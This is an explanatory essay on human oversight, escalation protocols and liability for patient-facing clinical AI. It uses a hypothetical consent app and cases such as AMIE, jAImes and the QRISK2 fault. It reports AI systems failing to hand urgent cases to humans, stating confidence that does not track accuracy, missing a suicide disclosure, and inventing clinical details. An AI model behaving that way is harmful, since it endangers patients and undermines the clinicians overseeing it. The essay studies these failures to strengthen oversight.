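NHS guidance requires a human to take the final decision when a service uses AI, so software companies often build a tool first and add a clinician at the end, according to *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024). A clinician who checks everything for every patient repeats much of the work that the tool was supposed to save, while one who checks less gives up some control over what happens to the patient. In both cases, the paper explains, the clinician may end up with the moral responsibility and the legal liability when something goes wrong. *A Relational Framework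 for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) points out that oversight also takes time and information that only the organisation can supply.

### Who does what

A consent app such as Consent-GPT creates at least four jobs. Someone has to approve what it may tell patients, read the transcripts, confirm that each patient has understood, and switch the app off if it is unsafe.

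A senior clinician in the relevant specialty should approve the content. For tubal ligation, this could be a gynaecologist who keeps a list of failure rates, each with its method, period, source and date of last review. The gynaecologist would need time for this before launch and after every update, and the authority to reject a version that fails. The developer would have to supply its test results and notify the gynaecologist of changes.

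Approval should include attempts to make the app fail. In *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, Nystrom (2020) observes that many manufacturers test their tools on ordinary cases that make the tools look good. Nystrom wants simulations to reveal when, how and where a tool could fail, so that risk managers can plan for those failures. For Jane's app, testers might play a patient who keeps asking about her periods, or one whose partner is typing the answers.

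How strict the approval should be depends on what the patient will do with the information. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of language models in intensive care into three tiers, based on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could reverse the resulting decision, and how much clinical judgement the output needs. The same text can therefore belong in different tiers. An explanation of tubal ligation is low-risk in a lecture for students, but Jane will use it to decide whether to have an operation that is meant to be permanent. The tiers come from discussion among six authors, and nobody has yet tested whether they make care safer.

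A trained nurse or junior doctor could act as reviewing clinician, reading the transcripts and passing the important passages to the surgeon. But the hospital has to schedule the reading, or it may not happen. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit, and the clinician seeing them received the transcript and a summary. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the visits, and in 16 of these (27%) they said they had not had a chance to review either document. When a trainee saw the patient, the transcript went to the trainee and not to the supervising senior doctor.

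These clinicians had agreed to take part in a study, so an ordinary clinic might well do worse. A hospital that sends 40 patients a week through an app and allows ten minutes to review each transcript needs almost seven hours of staff time each week. The hospital could also set its booking system to prevent anyone from confirming an operation until someone has signed off the transcript.

The treating physician should confirm the patient's understanding, as the GMC's guidance already requires. Asking Jane for her own estimate of the ten-year risk would take only a few minutes, but it should happen days before the operation. A surgeon who discovers a misunderstanding on the morning of the operation, with the theatre booked and the team waiting, will be tempted to carry on. The hospital should tell surgeons that they may postpone in such cases and will not be held accountable for the lost theatre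 time.

Any clinician should be able to stop the app for a single patient, and a named safety lead should be able to suspend it for everyone, at any hour, without asking the developer first. In Boston, a physician watched every conversation with AMIE live and had to interrupt if anyone seemed at immediate risk of harm, if the AI caused the patient serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations met these criteria, although with so few, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The supervising physicians still spoke up three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

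Suspending the app is only realistic if enough staff can still explain operations themselves.

### When the system must hand over to a person

An escalation protocol specifies what triggers a handover, who receives it, how quickly they must act and what record they keep. For a consent app, it might look like this (the time limits are only examples):

| Trigger | Recipient | Time limit | In the meantime |
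|---|---|---|---|
| A question the app cannot answer, or one the patient asks twice | Reviewing clinician | Two working days | The patient sees who will reply and when |
| A symptom that may need urgent care | Clinician on duty | Minutes | The app shows emergency contacts and stops discussing the operation |
| Doubt about capacity, or signs of pressure from someone else | Treating physician, who sees the patient alone | Before the patient signs anything | The hospital puts the operation on hold |
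| A figure outside the approved list | Clinician who approves the content | One working day | The app withholds the figure |

The record of each handover should contain the patient's exact words, the time of the alert, the name of the person who took it, and what that person told the patient. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, recommends that clinicians also receive a short trace of the inputs, the evidence the system retrieved and the constraints it checked, rather than a persuasive explanation written by the system. Such an explanation could mislead the clinician as easily as the patient.

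An alert helps only if someone is on duty to receive it. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a protocol used for Sona, a mental health chatbot. If a participant reported suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, the software alerted a team of clinicians in a messaging channel. The clinician who took the case posted an "eyes" emoji to tell the others. In a second phase, a language model also checked each finished conversation for signs of suicidal thinking. Clinicians covered the channel during business hours in the first phase and around the clock, five days a week, in the second.

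On average, they began trying to contact the participant about 11 minutes after an alert, but they reached only 25 of 81 participants (31%) in the first phase and 73 of 172 (42%) in the second, when they could also send text messages. This would count as a success under a protocol that limits only the time to the first phone call. The protocol should also limit the time until someone speaks to the patient, and specify what happens if nobody can. For most problems, a surgical team can simply delay the operation until someone has spoken to Jane, but this doesn't help if she is at home with a dangerous symptom.

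Some projects rely on slower methods than automatic alerts. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, the protocol for a trial with heart patients, describes a system that cannot send such alerts to staff. The researchers plan to check its logs daily and refer patients by hand where necessary. They tell patients to seek help themselves for chest pain, fainting and other listed dangers. The researchers are candid about the system's limits, but their plan relies on patients to recognise an emergency.

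### How often the handover fails

Automated health systems often fail to hand a case to a human when they should. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small language models on 320 invented healthcare cases, 100 of which called for a human. The researchers told the models to look for missing or conflicting information and for late warning signs, and explained that a missed handover was worse than an unnecessary one. The models still missed between 32% and 97% of the handovers. One model answered 91% of the cases that needed a human, and another asked for clarification in 70% of them and escalated only 10%. The models often mentioned the warning sign in their written reasons but still chose a weaker action.

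Escalating whenever the system is unsure, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends, did not work in this test. The models' average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. When Zheng and colleagues tuned a rule that used confidence alone, it changed none of the models' actions.

Simple text rules did better. The researchers wrote rules that searched each case for contradictions, missing facts and dangerous symptoms, then combined the results with the model's confidence to produce a risk score. A high enough score forced a handover. This cut missed handovers to between 12% and 24% but increased unnecessary ones. For the largest model, missed handovers fell from 32 to 24 while unnecessary ones rose from about 4 to 16. By the study's scoring formula, the change is worthwhile only if a missed handover is more than twice as bad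 as an unnecessary one. The researchers assumed it was five times as bad, which seems reasonable for chest pain but perhaps not for a question about scars.

The rules also missed all 30 paraphrases that the researchers had written to avoid the rules' wording, though they matched all 30 phrases they were built to find. Patients will avoid that wording without trying, as Jane would if she wrote that her partner "would be so let down" and never used a word such as "pressure".

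These were small models, and a single author decided the correct action for each invented case. Stronger systems can do much better, but they vary widely. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that deal directly with patients, pass rates for clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%. The best agents noticed risks specific to the patient, such as a request for a beta-blocker from someone with asthma. The agents differed even more in triage, which is closer to the skill required for an escalation protocol. A hospital therefore has to test the system it intends to buy, because it can learn little from another model's results.

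A capable model does not guarantee that an escalation protocol works. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of jAImes, a public chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease in Germany. The chatbot used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write its replies and had instructions to direct anyone who mentioned suicide to emergency services. One user explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, but the chatbot did not give the emergency response. Nobody was monitoring the conversations live, and the team discovered the failure only in a review after the 129 days.

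The same study shows why a hospital should not rely on software to choose which transcripts people read. An automated check rated 1,803 of the conversations as good. Clinicians then reread a random 100 of these and found clinically critical errors in four. At that rate, about 70 of the 1,803 would contain such an error, though with a sample this small the number could be from about 30 to 180. Reviewing clinicians should therefore also read a random sample of transcripts that raised no alarm. For patient-facing systems without a clinician in each conversation, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* similarly proposes using recordings and transcripts to check whether the system escalates the right cases and whether the criteria need changing.

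Another option is to limit what the system may do alone. Habli and colleagues describe "decision referral", in which AI makes only the decisions it can make with high certainty and leaves the rest to clinicians, who do not recheck the AI's decisions. A consent app, for example, might be allowed to explain what a laparoscopy is but not to advise Jane on whether to have one.

### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

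*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a design that sends every case to a physician. The system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), interviews patients but gives them no individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A second AI agent screens each reply for such advice and can revise it up to three times. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them if necessary, and approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician can do this when convenient and remains accountable for the decision.

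Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

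| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier study had spent on a full text consultation. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with human interviewers is less fair than it looks, because physicians normally form and share a diagnosis during a consultation and these ones had not been trained to avoid doing so. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the g-AMIE study and employed all its authors.

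The reviewing physicians did not reliably improve the result. Their edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios, and made them worse in 21.7%. In 43.3% of cases, independent raters judged that the physician had not edited the patient message appropriately. But physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up recommendations. Some of the apparent failures may reflect disagreement between physicians about what a good note looks like.

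Better working conditions might help. The reviewers had received no training in the task, found g-AMIE's long notes tiring, and told interviewers that they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly. Trials that plant errors and count how many of them clinicians find are a better test of whether such reviews protect patients. The g-AMIE design does provide a clear record of which physician approved which advice.

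Other designs have a person check each reply during the conversation, or involve one only when needed. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot run by the health company Alan, in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. This limits how long a patient can hold a false belief, but takes up a doctor's time. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, sends those it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The reply is then added to the system's knowledge base, so the next worker who asks the same question doesn't have to wait.

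In Jane's case, g-AMIE's restriction would have missed the main problem. "Less than 1%" is general information, not a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to her, so a filter for individual advice would probably let it through. A consent app therefore needs a separate control on the numbers it gives patients.

### After someone finds an error

Suppose the reviewing clinician notices the bare "less than 1%" in Jane's transcript. The first concern is her safety. If she has not had the operation, the hospital should postpone it until someone has corrected the figure with her. If she has, she still needs the correction, because a woman who believes she cannot conceive may not recognise the symptoms of an ectopic pregnancy.

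Jane should then hear what was wrong, what the right figure is for her method and who will answer her questions. The GMC expects doctors to be open and honest with patients when something goes wrong. In the Boston study, the supervising physician spoke to each patient right after the chat and corrected any errors. That timing is ideal but expensive. A hospital that reviews transcripts later should at least name the person who will call the patient, or the surgeon and the reviewing clinician may each assume the other has done it.

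Before the developer fixes the fault, the safety lead should preserve the transcript, the model version, its instructions, the list of approved figures at the time of the error, and the record of who reviewed what. An update can make the original error impossible to reproduce. Lange and colleagues kept the model versions, instructions and knowledge base of jAImes fixed throughout their 129-day study and logged later changes, so they could tell which configuration had failed.

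Other patients may have received the same sentence. A language model can phrase the same mistake in many ways, so a search for the exact words will miss some of them. Someone should look for every conversation that gave a failure rate without stating the time period it covered. Lange and colleagues could not contact anyone because jAImes's users were anonymous. They reconsidered anonymity after the missed suicide disclosure but kept it, reasoning that people disclose stigmatised worries more readily when nobody can identify them. A hospital can contact the patients who used its consent app because it knows who they are.

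Finally, the hospital should report the error through its own incident system and to the developer, whose other customers may be using the same text. In the UK it can also report faults in medical software to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The report should identify the kind of failure, because the remedies differ. Lange and colleagues distinguish gaps in the system's knowledge, lapses in its robustness and failures to escalate. The error in Jane's failure rate is a knowledge gap, so the remedy is better source material rather than new emergency instructions. If the hospital cannot fix the fault quickly, the safety lead has to decide whether to suspend the app for that operation or altogether.

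### What staff need to learn

Sand, Duran and Jongsma (2021), in *Responsibility beyond design*, argue that debates about medical AI concentrate on the design of systems and on blame after harm, and neglect what physicians must do to prevent harm. They examined the tasks that trainee radiologists must master before they may work unsupervised, and found no mention of technical skills. They propose adding six duties:

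- tell patients how uncertain the system's output is;
- judge whether an output is plausible, given what went into the system;
- know what data the system uses and how good they are;
- watch for a decline in one's own skills;
- know which task the system can do, and what it cannot do;
- monitor the system's performance over time.

Sand and colleagues wrote about software that reads medical images, but most of the list also applies to consent. For example, a surgeon who understands the app's limits will check whether it had any information about the planned technique.

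The warning about skills may matter even more for consent than for radiology. If junior doctors no longer explain operations, they will get less practice at noticing poor explanations, and in ten years the senior doctors reviewing transcripts may never have explained an operation themselves. A hospital could therefore keep a share of consent conversations for human staff, which would also ensure that it has people who can take over when the app is off.

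The last duty is harder to assign to a surgeon, because someone who reads a few transcripts a week cannot see that an update has made the app slightly worse for several hundred patients. The safety lead can see this if the hospital collects the data. Sand and colleagues address physicians, but this duty requires an organisation's support.

Medical training already gives trainees more responsibility in steps. In the scheme Sand and colleagues describe, a trainee first observes, then works under direct supervision, then with help available on request, then with supervision at a distance, and finally supervises others. New reviewers of transcripts could follow the same path. Their supervisors could occasionally insert transcripts with known errors to check whether the reviewers find them.

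Reviewers also need to learn to check a figure against an outside source rather than ask the system whether it is sure. Di Palma and colleagues cite an evaluation of ten language models in which asking that question, without giving any new clinical information, lowered diagnostic accuracy because the models changed more right answers than wrong ones.

Many staff know little about what to do after an AI error. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff in one Romanian hospital and university network. Respondents averaged 11.6 out of 20 on a test of who is responsible for AI errors and how to report them. Only 35.8% had received training on AI errors, although 39.4% had witnessed an error or a near miss. A quarter (24.8%) were familiar with the EU AI Act, which also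 deals with staff training.

Nurses had the lowest average score, 9.8, and were the least confident about telling patients of an error and reporting it. This is a concern for a consent protocol because a nurse may well be the reviewing clinician or the person Jane confides in before surgery. Staff who knew more about liability were more confident about disclosing errors, even when compared with others in the same role. The survey cannot show that training would produce that confidence, and it included only 27 nurses.

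Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues (2026), in *NAIL-G*, propose a curriculum for nurses that could help fill this gap. Its five domains are basic knowledge of AI tools, safety, law and ethics, equity, and communication and governance. Besides how to use the tools, it teaches nurses to verify outputs, disclose that they used AI, learn from incidents and raise concerns about unsafe systems. The curriculum draws on 14 existing frameworks and guidance documents, but its effect on nurses' practice is still unknown. Training nurses to raise concerns will also achieve little in a hospital where nobody has the authority to act on them.

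### The protocol applied to Jane

With these measures in place, Jane's surgeon would enter the planned technique before Jane opens the app. The app would draw its figures from the gynaecologist's list and cover a checklist of topics that every patient must see. A reviewing clinician would read the transcript within two working days, and the surgeon would speak to Jane the week before the operation.

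| Problem in Jane's conversation | Check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate with no period | Every figure must state its period and method | Stopped before Jane sees it |
| Tubes that may be "blocked, tied or cut" | The surgeon enters the technique in advance | Stopped before Jane sees it |
| Pain mentioned only after she complains | Checklist of topics | Stopped before Jane sees it |
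| No mention of ectopic pregnancy | Checklist of topics | Stopped, if the topic is on the list |
| IUDs offered with no failure rate | Alternatives need comparable figures | Stopped, if the hospital adopts this rule |
| A promise about her periods that the same message contradicts | Reviewing clinician | Corrected, but after Jane has read it |
| Her worry about upsetting her partner | Trigger for possible pressure | Uncertain |

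The approved list works only if the app cannot show a number without its time period and method. If the list gave only a range, such as 0.5% to 4%, then "less than 1%" would be accepted.

The remark about her partner is the least certain to be caught, because the app would have to recognise an ordinary sentence as a possible sign of pressure. If the app missed it, the reviewing clinician might still notice, and the surgeon could ask Jane in private whose idea the operation was. If she is under pressure and hides it, the app, the clinician and the surgeon could all miss it, though the clinician and surgeon could also miss it if no software were involved.

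A wrong estimate of Jane's personal risk of complications could also go undetected, because the approved list would contain nothing to compare it with. The hospital could forbid personal risk estimates, or allow them only from a calculator it has tested separately.

The protocol would also fail to catch an error in the approved list. The gynaecologist might reasonably adopt the CREST figures and give a ten-year rate of 1.85% across all methods. If the newer survey estimate of 8.4% is closer to the truth, the app would show Jane the wrong number, along with its time period and source. The reviewing clinician would compare it with the list and find that it matched. The surgeon would ask Jane what she had understood, hear "about 2% over ten years" and be satisfied. The clinician and surgeon would both have done their jobs, and only the people who chose and maintained the figures could have prevented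 the error.

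## The case that developers and health organisations should answer

If the hospital's approved list contains the wrong failure rate, Jane's surgeon can follow the protocol and still mislead her. Many writers on medical AI think it would be unfair to hold the surgeon responsible. They think whoever could have foreseen and prevented the error should answer for it, even if someone else was the last to speak to the patient.

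Supporters of this view appeal to safety as well as fairness. A surgeon who loses a lawsuit over a developer's mistake may take more care with the next patient, but cannot repair the software. The developer can repair it for every patient at once, but has less reason to do so if someone else pays the damages.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the command to close, whether or not the valve closed. The valve stuck open, but the light was out, so the operators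 thought it was shut. Much of the blame fell on them.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a legal version of this argument in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. A clinician becomes a liability sink by absorbing legal liability for an AI system's recommendation despite having little control over it, much as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component.

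They trace the problem to the usual design of decision-support tools. The software uses a patient's electronic data to recommend a treatment, such as starting insulin, and the clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it. Developers have a commercial reason to prefer this design, because a product that supports a clinician reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one that makes the diagnosis. But the clinician may not know, for example, that the tool is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may also lead them to doubt their own judgement.

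If the patient comes to harm, the clinician is the easiest person to sue. To win against the developer, the patient must find and prove a defect in opaque software, which takes expensive experts. A negligence claim against the clinician requires less evidence, particularly about causation. English law also makes employers liable for their employees' negligence (vicarious liability), so the clinician's employer normally pays and the patient can count on a defendant with money. The clinician can try to recover a share of the damages from the developer, but faces the same problems of proof, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims.

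It matters whom the court blames even if the employer pays. Vicarious liability depends on a finding that the doctor was at fault, and Smith, Birchley and Ives point out in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even when someone else covers the damages. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in safety incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Many cope partly by learning from what went wrong, but when nobody understands why the software made its error, this is difficult and they may learn only to stop using it.

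Lawton and colleagues also compare the clinician to the driver of a partly automated car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, yet a British driver would probably still be liable. This comparison fits an intensive care doctor acting on an alarm better than it fits Jane's surgeon, who has days to read a transcript.

Clinicians and patients seem to expect the doctor to be liable. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) draws on mock consultations in which clinicians used imitation AI tools while discussing starting insulin or having a caesarean section with actors playing patients. The researchers found universal agreement that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This is evidence of what people believe about the law, which may differ from what a court would decide. The researchers also warn that clinicians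 may switch off tools they find burdensome. The MPS Foundation paid for the work. Its parent, the Medical Protection Society, indemnifies doctors against claims and so has an interest in where liability falls.

### Following or rejecting the output

Smith, Birchley and Ives argue that a clinician who uses an opaque system can be at fault whatever they do. The developer warns that the system makes mistakes and that clinicians must check its output, but also sells it as able to find things clinicians miss. The clinician is then at fault if a patient is harmed because they followed a wrong output or rejected a right one. Because the system cannot show how it reached an output, the clinician cannot tell which of these mistakes they are about to make.

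Suppose, for illustration, that the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 95 of 100 cases, the clinician alone does so in 85, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 18 or 19 cases, and the system will be right in about 14 of these. A clinician who overrules the system at every disagreement will therefore correct about four errors and introduce about 14. A clinician who always follows the system does better for patients but approves five wrong answers, and could face a complaint about each.

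The dilemma is less severe when the clinician has knowledge that the system lacks. Smith, Birchley and Ives discuss an experimental program, never used on patients, that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them so intensively that fewer of them died. A doctor should recognise that sending such a patient home would be dangerous. But a doctor on a crowded winter ward could miss this, and Smith, Birchley and Ives would then hold doctor and developer jointly responsible.

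The dilemma also holds only if a bad outcome means the clinician was at fault, but negligence law requires no more than reasonable care. A court might excuse a doctor who followed a well-tested system or one who had good reasons to reject its advice. But the patient would then receive nothing from the doctor or the employer, and would have to bring the harder claim against the developer. Protecting clinicians therefore helps patients only if someone else becomes easier to sue or pays without a lawsuit.

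Smith, Birchley and Ives think that developers meet the ordinary conditions for moral responsibility because they act voluntarily and can foresee the consequences. Nobody forces a company to sell medical software. Clinicians have less choice if a national body recommends a system, the hospital buys it, their insurer expects them to use it and the patient asks for it. The developer, like a hospital that adopts a language model, can expect errors but cannot predict each one. Smith, Birchley and Ives call these errors "foreseeably unforeseeable", and think the developer can also expect some clinicians to act on them. They think that warning users relieves the developer of some of its responsibility, but not all of it.

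Jane's failure rate does not raise this dilemma, because her surgeon could look it up. But a GP who wants to check one patient's risk of a heart attack has no published figure to compare it with.

### The QRISK2 fault

QRISK2 was a formula that British GPs used to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. It helped them decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. ClinRisk developed the calculator, and the software company TPP built it into SystmOne, its patient record system. The opacity of modern AI did not cause the fault, because QRISK2 was an ordinary statistical formula.

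SystmOne could fill in the calculator automatically from the patient's record. The calculator and the records used different codes for medical conditions, so somebody had to match them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said some codes were missing before it integrated the tool and that errors in the matching made this worse. If the calculator does not recognise the code for a condition, it cannot count that condition towards the patient's risk.

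TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and scores going back to 2009 might have been wrong. It estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The UK regulator of medical devices, MHRA (2016), said that the calculator might have overestimated or underestimated a patient's risk, but that the overall risk to those affected was low.

The two descriptions are compatible, because most of the errors were small. According to NHS England's letter to GPs, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, tests found a fairly small average gap between the original and recalculated scores. The main danger was to patients whose score had been on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. Until 2014 the threshold for statins was a ten-year risk of 20%. After that, official guidance recommended them for people with a risk above 10% if lifestyle changes did not help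 or were not appropriate. A GP might never have offered statins to a patient whose true risk was 12% but whose displayed risk was 9%.

A GP could have exposed the fault by clearing the calculator and typing in the patient's details, or by using the online version, since both methods gave correct scores. But automatic entry is meant to save that work. TPP was much better placed to find the fault, since it could have run the calculator on invented patients whose correct scores it knew. The errors still lasted for about seven years. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that the MHRA had ordered the tool disabled and would investigate whether it should have stayed active for so long after problems came to light.

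TPP said publicly that SystmOne presented QRISK2 as "an advisory tool" (Digital Health, *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP*, 2016). This was true, and guidance told GPs to combine the score with clinical judgement. But GPs could not tell from clinical judgement that the software had left a diagnosis out of the calculation.

TPP corrected the software and gave practices lists of affected patients, but GPs had to repair the harm. NHS England's clinical directors wrote that patients with a clinically significant error must learn about it, how it happened, what it meant for their care and what they could do. The conversation was difficult if a patient was taking statins and the recalculated score was below 10%, because the drug might have lowered the score and nobody could know what the risk would have been without it. The directors suggested telling the patient about this uncertainty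 and letting them continue treatment or try stopping.

NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50 for each affected patient, funded by TPP. That is about £650 for an average practice and at most about £1.75 million nationally. NHS England described the payment as a contribution to costs. In return, a practice had to review each patient's record, start any necessary treatment by the end of October 2017 and sign a declaration that it had "addressed any risk associated with the QRISK2 code mapping error". A practice that did not sign could lose the money.

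Giving GPs the clinical work made sense because they knew the patients and could prescribe. None of these official documents blamed them for the wrong scores. But the practices had to vouch for the repair of a fault they had not caused, for a payment that would cover only a few minutes of a doctor's time.

As one solution, Lawton and colleagues prefer systems that predict the results of different treatments to systems that recommend one, because a prediction leaves doctor and patient more room to decide together. The QRISK2 fault also shows a limit of this solution, since QRISK2 gave a prediction and GPs could not see that it was wrong. Lawton and colleagues accept that someone must still be liable for defective information, and they suggest treating the software as a medical device under a reformed product liability law.

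### Who should pay

In a hypothetical case from 2015, SystmOne gave a woman a risk score of 9% when her true risk was 12%. Her GP did not offer her a statin, and a year later she had a heart attack. The GP had probably done nothing wrong, so a negligence claim against the GP would fail.

The most direct alternative is to make developers liable for errors in their software. Smith, Birchley and Ives argue that a company with no such liability has no incentive to make a system safer than profit requires. They would treat the company as a single responsible party, because it may be impossible to find out which employee's work led to a harmful recommendation.

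In this example the woman could easily prove that the software was faulty, since TPP has admitted it. Proving that the fault caused her heart attack would be much harder. If statins prevent about a third of heart attacks in people like her, she would probably have had one anyway, and a court deciding what was more likely than not would reject her claim. Every other patient in her position would fail for the same reason, even if the error had caused heart attacks among them. Liability would then put little pressure on developers.

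Another approach is to hold an organisation liable if it requires clinicians to use the tool, since those clinicians did not choose to trust it. *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows* proposes that clinicians and hospitals be jointly liable for now, with insurers or institutional authorities covering the claims, because patients can rarely seek redress directly from developers. A hospital can also negotiate a contract with the developer, which neither Jane nor her surgeon can do.

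This would work well for Jane but less well for the woman with the wrong risk score. GPs in the UK often own their practices, so a claim against the practice would fall largely on the same doctors.

The remaining approach is for clinicians and developers to pool the risk of using AI, as Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argue in *Accidental injustice*. They write that English courts would currently probably find the clinician alone negligent, because the clinician is legally closest to the patient. Developers profit if a product succeeds but do not share the risk of its failure. Judges can extend negligence law only in small steps, so Parliament would have to create a pooling scheme. Until it does, Fotheringham and Smith want professional guidance on how clinicians can avoid breaching their duty of care.

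They cite two British statutes as models. The first, the Compensation Act 2006, covers mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many patients had worked for several employers who exposed them to asbestos, and could not show which exposure caused the disease. The courts allowed them to sue any employer whose negligence had materially increased the risk, and the Act made each such employer liable for the full damages. An employer that pays can then seek contributions from the others.

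The second model is the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was negligent.

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that the difficulty of fitting AI into a fault-based system is another reason to compensate medical injuries without proof of fault.

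| Approach | Who would pay the woman with the wrong score | What she would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | The software company | The score was wrong because of a defect, and this caused her heart attack |
| Organisational liability | The GP practice | The practice required the tool, and its error caused her heart attack |
| Rule modelled on mesothelioma | Any party at fault, in full | That party's negligence materially increased her risk |
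| Insurer pays first, or no-fault fund | An insurer or a fund | The wrong score caused her heart attack |

Only the rule modelled on mesothelioma cases would solve her problem with causation, though she would still have to prove that someone was negligent. A legislature could combine that rule with payment by an insurer.

Pooling could also weaken the incentive to make software safe. If every developer pays the same amount, careful companies subsidise careless ones. But the schemes that Lawton and colleagues describe would use actuarial methods, so a company with a poor record could pay more.

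A harmed patient may want more than money. *Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI-driven decision support, says that solutions such as risk pooling need to be based on a service where patients and clinicians can complain, find out what caused the harm and have it recognised. The woman with the heart attack might want to know why her score was wrong as much as she wants compensation.

### The American doctors' two demands

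In June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, adopted policies stating that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions on its own. Under these policies, physician oversight is essential wherever AI is used in patient care. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, clinical AI tools must also work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and remain subject to liability rules.

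Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's October framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can shift the cost of a claim from a vendor to its customer. The AMA's argument is that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

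In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals, insurers and vendors that require clinicians to use a particular product would be responsible for any harmful errors that result. Nashville Medical News described an earlier AMA policy with a similar demand, that whoever mandates an AI system must take on all applicable liability.

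The AMA wants physicians to direct the use of AI but not to be held liable for certain failures. These demands can be compatible, because physicians cannot oversee parts of a system that they cannot see. In one of the AMA's examples, an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the physician has no way to verify the inputs. The GPs who used QRISK2 were in a similar position, and holding them liable would not have made them better at finding errors in the codes.

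It is hard to decide what "as intended" means. Developers write the instructions for their products and could tell physicians to verify every output. A GP who accepted a QRISK2 score would then have broken the instructions and lost the protection, even though they could not realistically have checked the score. With looser instructions, the law might protect a surgeon who skimmed Jane's transcript and ignored a failure rate with no time period.

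A better test would be whether a competent physician, with the time and information available, could have caught the error. This would protect the GPs, but it would protect Jane's surgeon only if the hospital had left no time to read the transcript or speak to her. Under this test, the AMA's two demands are consistent. Without it, the AMA would be offering physician oversight as a safeguard while exempting some physicians who fail to provide it.

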